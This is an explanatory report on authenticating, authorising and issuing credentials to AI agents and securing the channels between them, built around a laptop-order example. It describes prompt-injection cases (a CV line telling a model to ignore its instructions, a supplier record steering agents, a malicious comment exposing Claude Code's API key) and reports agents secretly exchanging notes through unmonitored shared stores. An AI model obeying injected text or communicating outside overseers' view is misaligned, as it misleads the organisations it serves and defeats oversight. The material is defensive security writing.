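# Managing the Credentials of AI Agents and the Channels Between Them

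## What credentials and channels are, and what agents change

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions with software tools, with limited human supervision. Organisations may want agents to do jobs such as managing calendars, analysing security data and deploying software, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Each of these jobs requires access to other computer systems, which use credentials to decide whether to let the agent in. Credentials are data that an actor presents to prove who it is or what it may do. Agents also hand work to one another, and a channel is any path by which one agent's output can reach another agent.

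Most of the technology for managing credentials and channels predates agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes agents' authorization protocols as mostly borrowed from web applications and human users. Booth and colleagues list some basic questions as still open, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how an organisation can limit an agent's permissions to what it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need.

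### An order for ten laptops

One small job serves as the example throughout. An employee asks a purchasing agent to order ten laptops for at most 15,000 dollars. The purchasing agent asks a supplier-checking agent for help. That agent reads the company's supplier database and replies, and the purchasing agent places the order.

Each agent runs in a loop, as described in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols. An ordinary program receives the request and sends it to a large language model, along with descriptions of the available tools and any earlier results. The model returns text that helps the program select a tool, and the program calls that tool. The program adds the tool's result to the text and sends everything to the model again, repeating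 the cycle until the model's output or the program's own logic ends the job. A tool may itself be another agent, and the purchasing agent calls the supplier-checking agent in this way.

In the draft, the program holds the credentials, and the model must never have access to them, because an attacker could trick the model into disclosing them.

### The basic terms

The purchasing agent is one of the company's many *digital entities*, which are software actors that other systems must recognise. Another is a backup script that runs every night under its own account. Researchers mostly call the digital identity of such an actor a "non-human identity", and these identities far outnumber those of people. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 for every human identity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)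 cites surveys by the security company CyberArk that put the figure at several dozen. Neither figure is for AI agents alone.

A *credential* lets the other side verify that an agent controls the identifier it presents. Kasselman and colleagues treat an identifier alone as insufficient, because anyone can type "purchasing agent" into a request. One example of a credential is a digital certificate whose matching secret key only the purchasing agent holds.

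*Authentication* means checking who an actor is. The supplier database authenticates the supplier-checking agent when it verifies that agent's certificate. One general NIST definition covers users, processes and devices, so it can include software. The guidelines behind NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity are narrower, because every subject in them is a natural person.

*Authorization* means deciding what an authenticated actor may do. The database might let the supplier-checking agent read a supplier's record but not change the supplier's bank details. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authorization from authentication, which people often confuse with it, because the two fail differently. Proof that a request came from the purchasing agent does not show that the employee wanted that purchase.

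An *access token* is a credential, usually short-lived, that specifies which service its holder may use and for what. The purchasing agent might hold one that works for an hour on the company's ordering system. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) describes how software gets such a token. The software asks for access, the owner of the data or service approves, and an authorization server checks the software's identity and issues the token. The software then presents the token to the service it wants to use, so the owner never has to share a password. Tokens come in several types, which differ mainly in what a thief can do with a copy.

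The *scope* of a token is the set of operations it permits. A token with read-only scope lets the supplier-checking agent look up records but not change them. Ordinary scopes are broad, however. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify the task or the recipient. Similarly, a scope that permits "create orders" doesn't include the number ten or the 15,000 dollars.

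*Channels* include the web request that carries the purchasing agent's question to the supplier-checking agent, and a shared folder where one agent saves a file and another opens it. Security standards often use the term more narrowly. NIST's glossary defines an "authenticated protected channel" as an encrypted connection whose initiator has verified the recipient, though the recipient need not verify the initiator. The broader meaning is more useful here because agents can communicate through things that nobody built for messages.

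*Prompt injection* is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so.

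### Where credentials and messages appear in the order

The table follows the laptop order from the request to the purchase.

| Step | Credential presented | Message between agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The employee signs in and makes the request | The employee's login, to the purchasing system | None |
| 2. The purchasing agent sends the request to its language model, whose output suggests checking suppliers first | The purchasing agent's own credential, to the model service | None |
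| 3. The purchasing agent asks for an access token for the job | The purchasing agent's own credential, to the authorization server | None |
| 4. The purchasing agent asks the supplier-checking agent which sellers are suitable | The access token, to the supplier-checking agent | The question |
| 5. The supplier-checking agent reads the supplier database | A read-only access token, to the database | None |
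| 6. The supplier-checking agent replies | None; the reply uses the connection from step 4 | The answer |
| 7. The purchasing agent places the order | Proof of authority to buy, to the seller | None |

The table leaves out some repetition. Each agent runs its loop several times and presents a credential to its model service each time.

The proof in step 7 can take different forms, such as a signed mandate. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, as *Law at the Speed of AI* describes it, the user signs a statement of what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the payment service. Of the current approaches a reader would look at first, most stop at the agent.

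*Law at the Speed of AI* calls this protocol the exception among current approaches because it takes steps towards a chain of authority, leading back to a human, that others can verify.

Step 5 involves no message between agents, since a database is not an agent. But any text a supplier has written in its own database record enters the supplier-checking agent's model, and part of it may reach the purchasing agent in step 6.

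An agent that passes one check in the table must still pass the next. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that a workflow needs a separate authorization decision at each boundary it crosses. Access to a document, for example, need not include authority to send it to anyone. The supplier-checking agent may be allowed to read negotiated prices in the database but not to send them to a rival seller. They also distinguish a *grant*, which gives an agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions, from an *approval*, which is a person's explicit yes to a sensitive step or to a wider grant. "Ten laptops for at most 15,000 dollars" is a grant. If the best quote were 15,400 dollars, the agent would need an approval to accept it.

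### What sets agents apart from older automation

Companies have let software act unattended for decades, usually through service accounts, which belong to programs. Surapani and colleagues describe a conventional service account as running a stable program against resources that its developers chose in advance. An older purchasing script, for example, would query one database, apply one rule and send one order form. An administrator could read the code and list every permission it needed.

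Nobody can draw up that list for the purchasing agent, because it chooses its own path to the goal. It might compare prices inside the company's systems, or it might send the price list to an outside analysis service, disclosing the prices to another company. Both paths end with the purchase of ten laptops, but Zhou and Zhang argue that permission for one path need not cover another, so a successful purchase doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority. A narrow grant of permission at the start may block useful work, while a broad one allows paths the employee would have refused.

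Agents can also keep working long after the user has left. NIST's guidelines for human logins include reauthentication, which checks that the person is still present and still intends to be logged in. An employee who asked for laptops on Friday afternoon cannot pass that check on Saturday. By then, a manager may have withdrawn the budget while the order sat in a queue. The supplier-checking agent may also keep working after the purchasing agent has changed its plan. If the seller's confirmation gets lost, the purchasing agent may retry the order, and the company receives twenty laptops.

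Otsuka and colleagues note that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. If all of them present the same key, the ordering system cannot identify which one placed an order, and the company cannot shut out one misbehaving instance without shutting out the rest. Giving each instance its own credential solves this, but proof that a trusted process is running does not guarantee what the process will do next.

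The last difference lies in the language model itself, which reads instructions and data as the same kind of text. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can stop that attack by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that came from the employee or from a supplier's record. Developers can lower the risk by marking outside text as data and training models to give it less weight, but David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever eliminate it.

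Some of this is familiar from ordinary software, such as backup scripts that run at night and cloud services that run in many copies. Surapani and colleagues say the combination is new: software that already had its own accounts now also interprets goals, selects tools and lets untrusted results shape its later decisions. That seems right, because a thousand copies of an agent may take many different paths, unlike copies of a fixed script, which all repeat one known behaviour. A line of text in a supplier's record can also redirect any copy of the agent that reads it.

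### Three kinds of failure

The wrong actor may hold a credential. Suppose a developer saves the purchasing agent's key in a settings file, and another program copies it and orders laptops to a different address. Anyone who holds a simple key like this can use it, so the seller cannot distinguish the purchasing agent from the thief and will log the order as the purchasing agent's. Sharing keys causes a milder version of the same confusion, and it is common. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% of organisations running agents on shared keys. The remedies are to keep the credential secret, make it expire soon, or make it useless without further proof from its rightful holder.

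None of those remedies helps when the right actor misuses a valid credential. For example, a seller's database record might contain a line telling any AI agent to recommend that seller above all others. If the supplier-checking agent passes the recommendation on, the purchasing agent could order ten poor laptops for 14,900 dollars. Every check would succeed, because the agent is genuine, its token is valid and the price is under the limit. The agent could also misjudge the sellers without an attack. Surapani and colleagues observe that even a token that demands proof of a secret key shows only that the agent holds the key, not that it selected the tool for an authorized purpose. The remedies for this problem control the agent's actions through narrower grants, checks on each order, and a person's approval for expensive orders.

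Agents may also exchange information through channels that nobody monitors. Suppose many copies of the purchasing agent can write to a shared store of price lists, and some begin leaving notes there about which orders go through without a manager's review. Each copy has permission to write to the store, and no one has stolen a credential. A security team that watches only the connection between the purchasing agent and the supplier-checking agent would miss the notes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found a similar exchange. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mainly through a shared package store and with only the permissions needed to install software.

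One failure can lead to another. If a note in the price-list store contains an access token that works for anyone with a copy, every agent that reads the note can act as the purchasing agent, and the seller's log will again show nothing unusual.

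## Registering and identifying each agent

A company can tell from its logs which agent placed an order only if that agent has its own identity. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, recommends giving every agent a unique identifier, its own credentials and its own permissions, all tied to the user or system that operates it. Most companies don't seem to do this yet. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. The others run agents on shared keys or people's credentials.

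### What an identity record holds

A company can begin with an inventory that has one record for each agent. The purchasing agent's record might look like this.

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | purchasing-agent | Logs and permission rules can refer to this agent and no other |
| Accountable owner | The head of procurement | A named person answers for the agent and decides whether the company still needs it |
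| Purpose | Buying office equipment | Reviewers can judge whether an action was part of the job |
| Model and version | The model's name and version, and the version of the agent's instructions | Reviewers can see whether the agent has changed since they approved it |
| Permitted tools | The supplier-checking agent and the ordering system | Administrators can compare the list with the tools the agent really has |
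| End date | 31 December, unless the owner renews it | The identity does not outlive the job |

The owner's name carries less legal weight than it may appear to. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper therefore proposes an independent registry that ties each AI system to one or more legal persons. A company's internal inventory gives the company someone to contact, but it cannot settle a dispute with an outside seller the way such a registry could.

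The model entry is also only a claim. Developers often publish a model card, which describes a model's training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card offers no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one the card describes. The model's name also doesn't identify the agent, because two agents can run on the same model with different instructions and tools, so the record needs the version of the instructions as well.

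### The agent type, the running copy and the user

"The purchasing agent" can mean a configuration (a model, instructions and a set of tools) or one running copy, such as the process that started at 9:14 on a particular machine. In either sense, the agent serves a user, who in the laptop order is the employee.

A company needs to identify an agent's configuration, each copy of the agent, and the employee it acts for, because it may have to act against any one of them alone. If the instructions contain a mistake, the company should withdraw the configuration and every copy that uses it. If a malicious supplier record has hijacked one copy, stopping that copy may be enough. If the employee resigns, the agent should lose the authority it had from that employee and continue to work for everyone else.

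Access tokens can already hold some of this information. Kasselman and colleagues describe a scheme in which one field of the token identifies the agent and another identifies the user it acts for. The service that receives the token must consider both when deciding whether to allow a request.

Copies are harder to name, particularly on platforms that run many agents for each customer. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an Anthropic employee, proposes that such a platform give each agent an opaque identifier (one with no readable meaning, such as a random string) and never reassign it. Otherwise, a new agent that received an old identifier could inherit permissions that the company had granted to its predecessor, and both agents' actions would appear in the same log history.

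### How SPIFFE identifies running software

Listing an agent in an inventory does not stop another program from using its name. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a specification for proving which software is on the other end of a connection, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Neither was designed for AI, but Kasselman and colleagues apply SPIFFE to agents because they regard an agent as a *workload*, the industry's word for a piece of running software.

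SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes two components that divide the work. The SPIRE Server keeps the list of identities and signs identity documents. The SPIRE Agent, which contains no AI despite its name, is a smaller program that runs on each machine and deals with the software there.

An administrator first registers the purchasing agent with the SPIRE Server. The entry pairs a SPIFFE ID with the conditions that a process must meet to receive it. The ID consists of a trust domain, such as the company, and a path within it, such as "billing/payments". In *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020), a payments service with that path must run on a machine in a certain security group, in a certain section of the company's computing cluster, under a certain service account, and from a certain container image (a packaged copy of a program with the files it needs).

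SPIRE then checks the machine, a step called node attestation. On Amazon's cloud, the SPIRE Agent obtains an identity document for the machine from Amazon and sends it to the SPIRE Server, which validates it with Amazon. The server can also request further details, such as the machine's group. If the checks succeed, the server issues the SPIRE Agent its own identity and sends it the registration entries that apply to that machine. A machine outside a large cloud can prove its identity in other ways, such as with a private key in a security chip or a single-use token from an administrator.

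SPIRE next checks the process. When the purchasing agent starts, it requests an identity from the SPIRE Agent on the same machine. The SPIRE Agent gets the caller's process number from the operating system, uses it to look up details such as the process's user account, file path and service account, and compares them with the registration entries. If the entry specifies the user account, a copy of the program started under a different one will fail this check.

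The purchasing agent presents no password or key when it makes this request, which solves an old problem with digital vaults. Many companies keep their programs' secrets in a vault, but a program then needs a first secret to open it, and someone has to store that secret somewhere. Vega notes that engineers sometimes call this first secret "credential zero". SPIRE replaces it with facts that the machine's operating system and the cloud provider can confirm.

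If the process matches an entry, the SPIRE Agent gives it a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document, or SVID. This is usually a certificate, signed by the SPIRE Server, that contains the SPIFFE ID and a public key. The SPIRE Agent generates the matching private key on the machine, so that key never crosses the network. The SVID lasts an hour by default, and SPIRE replaces it automatically before it expires. An SVID can also be a signed token, but Vega advises using certificates whenever possible because an attacker who intercepts a token can reuse it.

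Finally, another agent has to verify the document. The supplier-checking agent has its own SVID and a *trust bundle*, which contains the public keys of the authorities in the trust domain. When the purchasing agent connects, it presents its certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The supplier-checking agent checks the certificate's signature against the trust bundle and confirms that the certificate has not expired. The purchasing agent checks the supplier-checking agent in the same way. Neither needs to contact the SPIRE Server during these checks, so they still work if the server is briefly down.

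### What the identity document leaves open

A valid SVID shows that the company's identity server signed a document for a process that met the registered conditions. That assurance depends on the security of the server and the keys. Vega warns that an attacker who controls the server's database could register their own software. An attacker who steals a workload's private key can impersonate the workload until the certificate expires.

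Even with secure keys, workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it. Suppose the purchasing agent loads its instructions from a settings database when it starts. Someone could add a line that favours one supplier, and the process would still have the right account, machine and container image. If the language model runs on another company's servers, that company could update the model without SPIRE detecting the change. A malicious supplier record could also manipulate the agent after SPIRE has issued its identity, and the agent would continue with the same valid certificate.

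According to Vega, authorization is also outside the scope of both SPIFFE and SPIRE, so the supplier database needs its own rules about what each SPIFFE ID may read.

The ID may not identify a single running copy of an agent. Every process that meets the conditions in an entry receives the same SPIFFE ID, so a thousand copies of the purchasing agent could share one. Otsuka and colleagues, however, say that workload identity distinguishes copies of an agent. To tell the copies apart, the company must register narrower conditions or record something else in its logs, such as the machine and the process number.

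Checking more before issuing a credential can reduce some of these gaps. Kasselman and colleagues call this *posture assessment*. It can cover the software's integrity, origin and configuration, and the result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, of what type and for how long. A check on the purchasing agent's instructions at this stage could catch the added line about a favoured supplier, but not a malicious record that the agent reads ten minutes later. The draft leaves the choice of checks to each organisation. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the draft's status page.

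### Identifiers that no single provider controls

SPIFFE is simplest to use inside one organisation. To verify the purchasing agent's certificate, an outside seller needs the company's trust bundle and, in Vega's account, must configure in advance which bundle belongs to which trust domain. This is reasonable for a regular supplier but cumbersome for a seller the agent has only just found.

*Decentralised identifiers* are meant for dealings between strangers. Anyone can look up an identifier's public keys in a registry, without depending on a single identity provider. People usually combine these identifiers with *verifiable credentials*, which are signed statements about a person, organisation or piece of software. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains how these credentials work. An issuer signs a statement, and a holder stores it and later presents it to a verifier.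 The verifier gets the public keys from the registry, which also lists revoked credentials. A holder can reveal only part of a credential, for example proving that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth.

The laptop buyer's company could issue a signed credential stating that the purchasing agent may buy office equipment. A seller could then check the signature without any earlier arrangement. The seller would still have to decide whether to trust the company, because a registry of keys can't establish whether a company is trustworthy.

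Binding Agent ID (BAID) uses these tools to tie an agent to a particular person and particular program code. Its motivating example is also a laptop purchase, in which a buyer's agent deals with a merchant's agent. Lin and colleagues argue that an ordinary key does not show who is operating the agent or whether someone has swapped its program.

To set up BAID, the user first stores biometric data in the agent's configuration on their own device, and the agent uses this data to check who is operating it. The user also proves to an approved institution that they are a real person, without revealing their personal details to anyone else. They then create an identity entry on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, and link an entry for the agent to it. The agent's entry lists its capabilities, roles and contact information so that other agents can find it.

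The agent's identifier comes from its program. If $P$ is the program, the identifier is

$$C_P = \text{CommitProg}(P),$$

where CommitProg computes a short value that serves as a fingerprint of the code. To authenticate, the buyer's agent runs in a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, which executes a program and produces a proof $\pi$ that the execution was correct. The merchant's agent then computes

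$$\text{Verify}(vk, C_P, x_{pub}, y, \pi) \rightarrow 1 \text{ or } 0.$$

Here $vk$ is a verification key, $x_{pub}$ is the input that the merchant's agent may see, and $y$ is the program's output. A result of 1 means that the registered program produced $y$ from $x_{pub}$ and a private input that stays hidden. The private input can include the biometric data, so the merchant's agent can learn that the registered user passed the check without seeing the data. The buyer's agent also presents a verifiable credential that states what the user has allowed it to do.

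Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that a verifier can check a proof in milliseconds. The design can detect a swapped program because different code would have a different fingerprint. It does little about prompt injection, because the registered program can run exactly as written on a malicious supplier record and produce a valid proof of a bad purchase. If the agent calls a language model on someone else's servers, a proof about the agent's own program does not show how that model reached its answer. The biometric check also requires the person to be present, which is awkward for an agent used mainly because it can work overnight.

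BAID and SPIFFE also treat software updates differently. A SPIFFE ID can stay the same when the company installs a new version of the purchasing agent. This keeps the agent's history in one place, but the ID doesn't show that the software has changed. BAID's identifier changes whenever the program does, which makes updates obvious. However, the user then has to register the agent again, and others may have to decide again whether to trust it. For a company's own inventory, the sensible compromise is a stable identifier with a separate entry for the version.

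### Creating, changing and removing agents

A company usually adjusts an employee's accounts when the employee joins, changes jobs or leaves. Pankit Desai, co-founder of the security company Sequretek, told PCQuest that the equivalent events for an agent are creation, update and deletion, and that companies may have no consistent record of them. A developer can create an agent inside a business application in under a minute without involving the central identity system. Desai suggests borrowing a practice called reconciliation, in which a company searches its applications for accounts that are missing from the central list. Without this search, an inventory that relies on developers to register their own agents will miss the ones that most need attention.

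Companies often automate changes to employees' accounts with SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard format and protocol for sending identity records between systems. When a company hires someone, its identity system can use SCIM to create that person's accounts in the email, payroll and ordering services, then remove those accounts when the person leaves. For the purchasing agent, the identity system could send one record to the ordering system and the supplier database, update it when the agent's owner changes, and delete it when the job ends.

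SCIM's original schemas cover users and groups, and several drafts would add agents. One of them, *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (Abbey and Cohen, 2025), expired in April 2026. *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026), a June draft by authors from Microsoft, Okta and Nextident, proposes a record format meant to work on any platform. That format is deliberately minimal, according to *SCIM Agent Governance* (IETF, 2026), a July draft that builds on it.

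The records in one such draft would contain much of what an inventory needs. NHIMG's *SCIM for AI extends lifecycle control to agent identities*, from a group that specialises in non-human identities, describes a format that links each agent to its owners, certificates and protocols. The format records each agent separately from the application that hosts it, so a company can remove one agent and leave the application running. It also includes a value that services can use to match an incoming token to the agent's record. None of these drafts is a standard yet, so a company that wants automated agent records today has to rely on what its vendors support. Deleting a record does not necessarily cancel a token the agent already holds.

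Several things can go wrong when no one manages this life cycle. The Kantara Initiative, a non-profit that works on digital identity, planned to extend its list of human identity risks to agents but found the problems different enough to need a separate list, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. The article reports three failures.

An *orphaned identity* is one that remains after the company retires its agent. Suppose a new product replaces the purchasing agent in March, but the ordering system keeps the old account. The account can still buy laptops, and nobody is responsible for it. Deleting accounts automatically through SCIM helps, and so does giving each account an end date, which works even when everyone has forgotten the agent.

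A *dormant credential* still works but is no longer used. The purchasing agent might have a key to a supplier's website that it needed for a single order last year. An attacker who finds that key can use it, perhaps unnoticed because the key may have no regular user. To prevent this, a company has to record when each credential was last used and withdraw the idle ones.

*Identity drift* occurs when an agent's capabilities change while its trust and authorization levels stay the same. Managers might approve the purchasing agent when it can only compare prices. Over the next year, developers give it a better model, a long-term memory and a tool for making payments, but the inventory still lists it as low-risk. An end date would not catch this, because the agent is in daily use. The company has to compare the agent's current model and tools with those on record and repeat the review when they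 differ.

Agents are harder to register and identify when they are created and shut down quickly. Kantara Initiative's *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026) notes that some agents exist for only seconds, and that company systems may struggle to create and revoke permissions fast enough. A manager can review a new type of agent by hand, but keeping records for thousands of copies that come and go in an afternoon requires software. Kantara's discussion group compiled these risks from its members' expertise and deliberately did not score them, so the list shows what can happen but not how often.

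### Agents that borrow a person's login

None of these measures helps if the agent acts under someone else's identity. NIST says that giving agents personal or company passwords has quickly become common. People also often run agents on an employee's computer under that employee's account. Both practices are convenient because the agent can immediately use everything the employee uses.

The difficulty comes from how websites keep users signed in. When the employee signs in to the ordering system, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with every later request so the employee doesn't have to sign in again. An agent that controls the browser sends the same cookie from the same computer, and the employee has already completed any extra check, such as entering a code from their phone. The ordering system therefore receives the same evidence of identity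 and logs the employee's name whether the employee or the agent clicks "buy". Unusually fast clicking might reveal the agent, but Kantara Initiative warns that agents are quickly becoming able to pass as human.

Suppose twenty laptops arrive when the employee wanted ten. The employee can blame the agent, and the company cannot tell from the log whether that is true. NIST describes this as a loss of *non-repudiation*, the ability to show who took an action so that they cannot credibly deny it. The agent also gets far more access than it needs, perhaps including the employee's email and payslips. If it misbehaves, the company cannot block its requests to the ordering system without also blocking the employee's.

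It is better to give the agent its own identity and let the employee delegate limited access to it. The ordering system can then record that the purchasing agent placed the order on the employee's behalf. A company can require this for its own staff and systems, but an online shop cannot control its customers' agents, which is why NIST considers consumer uses the harder problem. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of exploring ways to give agents credentials tied to their users. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy to use.

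## Issuing, protecting and withdrawing credentials

An agent with its own identity needs its own credentials instead of the employee's password. Anyone who steals one may be able to act as the agent until that credential stops working.

### Keys, bearer tokens and sender-constrained tokens

Suppose a laptop seller lets business customers order through an API, an interface that other programs can call. The seller gives the company an *API key*, a long random string, and the purchasing agent's program includes it in every order. The seller's server looks up the string in its records and accepts the order if it finds a match. The key is *static*, meaning it stays the same until someone replaces it.

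Giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial version running, as NIST acknowledges. But the key doesn't prove who is using it, and it usually gives broad access to the service. The purchasing agent's key might also let its holder read past orders or change the delivery address.

A *bearer token* also works for anyone who holds a copy, but the authorization server can limit its use. For example, the server can issue a token that expires after ten minutes, permits only new orders and works only at this seller. If the agent sent that token to the supplier database by mistake, the database should reject it. A bearer token that lasts for months loses much of this advantage.

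A *sender-constrained token* can have the same limits, and whoever presents it must also prove possession of a particular private key.

| | Static API key | Bearer token | Sender-constrained token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief needs | A copy of the key | A copy of the token | The token and the use of a private key |
| Usual lifetime | Until someone replaces it | Minutes to months | Minutes to months |
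| Limits on use | Often none within the service | Operations, service and expiry | Operations, service and expiry |
| What the service checks | That the key is in its records | That the token is valid for this request | That the token is valid and the sender holds the private key |

According to NIST, copies of keys and tokens turn up in places such as configuration files, notes and logs that many people can read, and an agent increases the risk of a leak as it carries credentials from one tool to another. Companies also often give short-lived agents credentials that outlast them. For example, a copy of the purchasing agent might finish its work in four minutes and leave behind a key that works for years.

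### How DPoP ties a token to a private key

Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP, is a standard way to make OAuth tokens sender-constrained. NIST expects it to prevent many kinds of token theft.

The purchasing agent's program first generates a key pair. The private key $sk$ stays on the machine, and the program can show the public key $pk$ to anyone. When the program asks the authorization server for an access token, it includes a short message that contains $pk$ and a signature made with $sk$. The server checks the signature and issues a token $a$ that contains $H(pk)$, a fingerprint of the public key. The hash function $H$ turns any data into a short value, and finding different data with the same value is practically impossible.

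The program then makes a new signed proof for every request. To place the laptop order, it computes

$$\text{proof} = \text{Sign}_{sk}(pk, m, u, t, j, H(a)),$$

where $m$ is the type of web request, $u$ is the address it goes to, $t$ is the time, $j$ is an identifier that the program never reuses, and $H(a)$ is a fingerprint of the token. The proof contains these values as well as the signature. The program sends the order, the token and the proof together.

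The seller's server accepts the request only if the token is valid and the proof passes these checks:

1. The signature matches the public key in the proof.
2. The request type and address match the request that arrived.
3. The time is recent, and the server has not already seen the identifier.
4. The token's fingerprint matches the token that came with the proof.
5. The public key's fingerprint matches the one inside the token.

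Suppose the seller's server writes the token to a log, and an intruder copies the token. The intruder can make a new key pair and sign a proof, but that proof will fail the fifth check because it wasn't signed with the purchasing agent's private key, which never left the agent's machine.

If the log contains the proof as well, the intruder can try to send both again. The proof works only for the same address and for a short time, and a server that records proof identifiers will reject the second use, but some servers don't record them. The signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, so while the proof is valid the intruder might be able to send a different order to the same address. A server can reduce this risk by requiring each proof to include a random value the server recently issued.

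DPoP does not help if the thief also gets the private key, for example because a developer saved it in the same folder as the token. A security chip can prevent anyone from copying the key, but malicious software on the machine may still be able to get signatures from the chip. If a prompt injection succeeds, the attacker doesn't need to steal anything, because the agent's program will sign the malicious order in the usual way.

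DPoP also does not protect the credential that the program uses to *obtain* tokens. Many applications identify themselves to the authorization server with a *client secret*, which is in effect a password for the application. A thief who has the client secret can generate a new key pair and request a token bound to it, and all five checks will succeed. Companies can avoid this by having the program authenticate with a private key or a short-lived certificate, such as the ones SPIRE issues, instead of a client secret.

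### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A program can use its workload identity to log in to the company's secrets vault. Otsuka and colleagues report that version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault can accept SPIFFE identities directly. The purchasing agent's program could therefore present its certificate and receive the seller's API key without storing any password.

Once the vault has released the key, however, the agent's environment contains it. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* shows the risk in a product that runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, inside GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The agent read comments and other text that strangers could write. Its developers had removed secrets from the environment of the tool that ran commands, but the tool that read files did not have the same protection. With that tool, the agent could read the API key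 for its own model service, and an attacker could have exploited this by posting a malicious comment.

A *credential proxy* avoids the problem by attaching the secret after the request has left the agent. In the laptop order, the purchasing agent would send its order to the proxy without a key. The proxy would check which agent sent it, confirm that the agent may order from this seller, add the key and forward the order. It would then return the seller's reply. The agent never sees the key, so no text in a supplier's record can make it disclose the key.

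In the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends combining a proxy with short-lived credentials. The proxy can obtain a new credential for each call, which limits the damage even if the proxy leaks one. Thakker considers a proxy the only way to keep the key out of the agent when a service accepts only static API keys.

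He also describes several ways companies get this wrong. One is to put a shared credential behind the proxy, which makes the agents look identical in the seller's log, as any shared key does. The proxy should authenticate each agent separately and, where the service allows it, use a separate credential for each.

Another mistake is to leave out a list of permitted destinations. Suppose the purchasing agent follows an instruction in a supplier's record to request a price list from an address that an attacker controls. If the proxy attaches the seller's key to every outgoing request, it will send the key to the attacker. Security engineers call such a proxy a *confused deputy*, a program that an unauthorized party can trick into misusing its authority. The proxy should attach each key only to requests for the service that issued it.

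A company can also protect the access token and overlook the *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. If the purchasing agent's access token expires after ten minutes but a refresh token is stored in the same folder, a thief who copies both may be able to keep getting new access tokens for weeks. Thakker also warns about keeping the vault on the agent's own machine. Doing so only moves the secret, since an intruder who controls the machine may reach the vault as well as the agent.

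Some research designs make the proxy check requests more closely before sending them. Zhou and Zhang describe one called SUDP, in which a custodian holds the credentials and carries out an operation only if it matches a standard description that the user has approved. An approval for ten laptops at 14,900 dollars would not let the agent order twenty. Ordinary proxies usually check much less, and a hijacked agent can still misuse any access they permit.

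### How long a stolen credential works

A credential stops being useful to a thief when it expires or when every service that accepts it has learned that the company withdrew it. The *exposure window* $E$ is the time from the theft to whichever happens first:

$$E = \min(L,\; D + R + C).$$

$L$ is the credential's remaining lifetime when it is stolen. $D$ is the time the company takes to detect the theft, $R$ is the time it then takes to revoke the credential, and $C$ is the delay before the last service stops accepting it.

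The last delay exists because services often don't check with the authorization server on every request. Many access tokens are self-contained, so a service can verify the signature and expiry time without contacting the server. Unless the service receives a list of revoked tokens, it will accept a stolen token until it expires, even if the token has been revoked. Other services ask the authorization server whether a token is still active, but they may reuse the answer for several minutes.

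Suppose someone steals the seller's API key 40 days before it expires. The company notices after three days and cancels the key four hours later, and the seller's servers discard their saved copies after another 15 minutes. The exposure window is three days, four hours and 15 minutes. If the key were stolen one day before it expired, the window would be one day, however slowly the company responded.

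If a theft is equally likely at any moment in a credential's total lifetime $T$, the mean remaining lifetime is $T/2$. That is 45 days for a 90-day key and five minutes for a ten-minute token. The mean exposure window may be shorter if the company responds quickly. Let $S = D + R + C$ be a fixed total response time. When $S$ is no longer than $T$, the mean window is

$$S - \frac{S^2}{2T},$$

and when $S$ is longer, the mean window is $T/2$.

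| Total response time | Mean window, 90-day key | Mean window, 10-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| The company never responds | 45 days | 5 minutes |
| 10 days | 9.4 days | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

A ten-minute token limits the damage even if nobody notices the theft, while the damage from a stolen 90-day key depends almost entirely on how fast the company responds.

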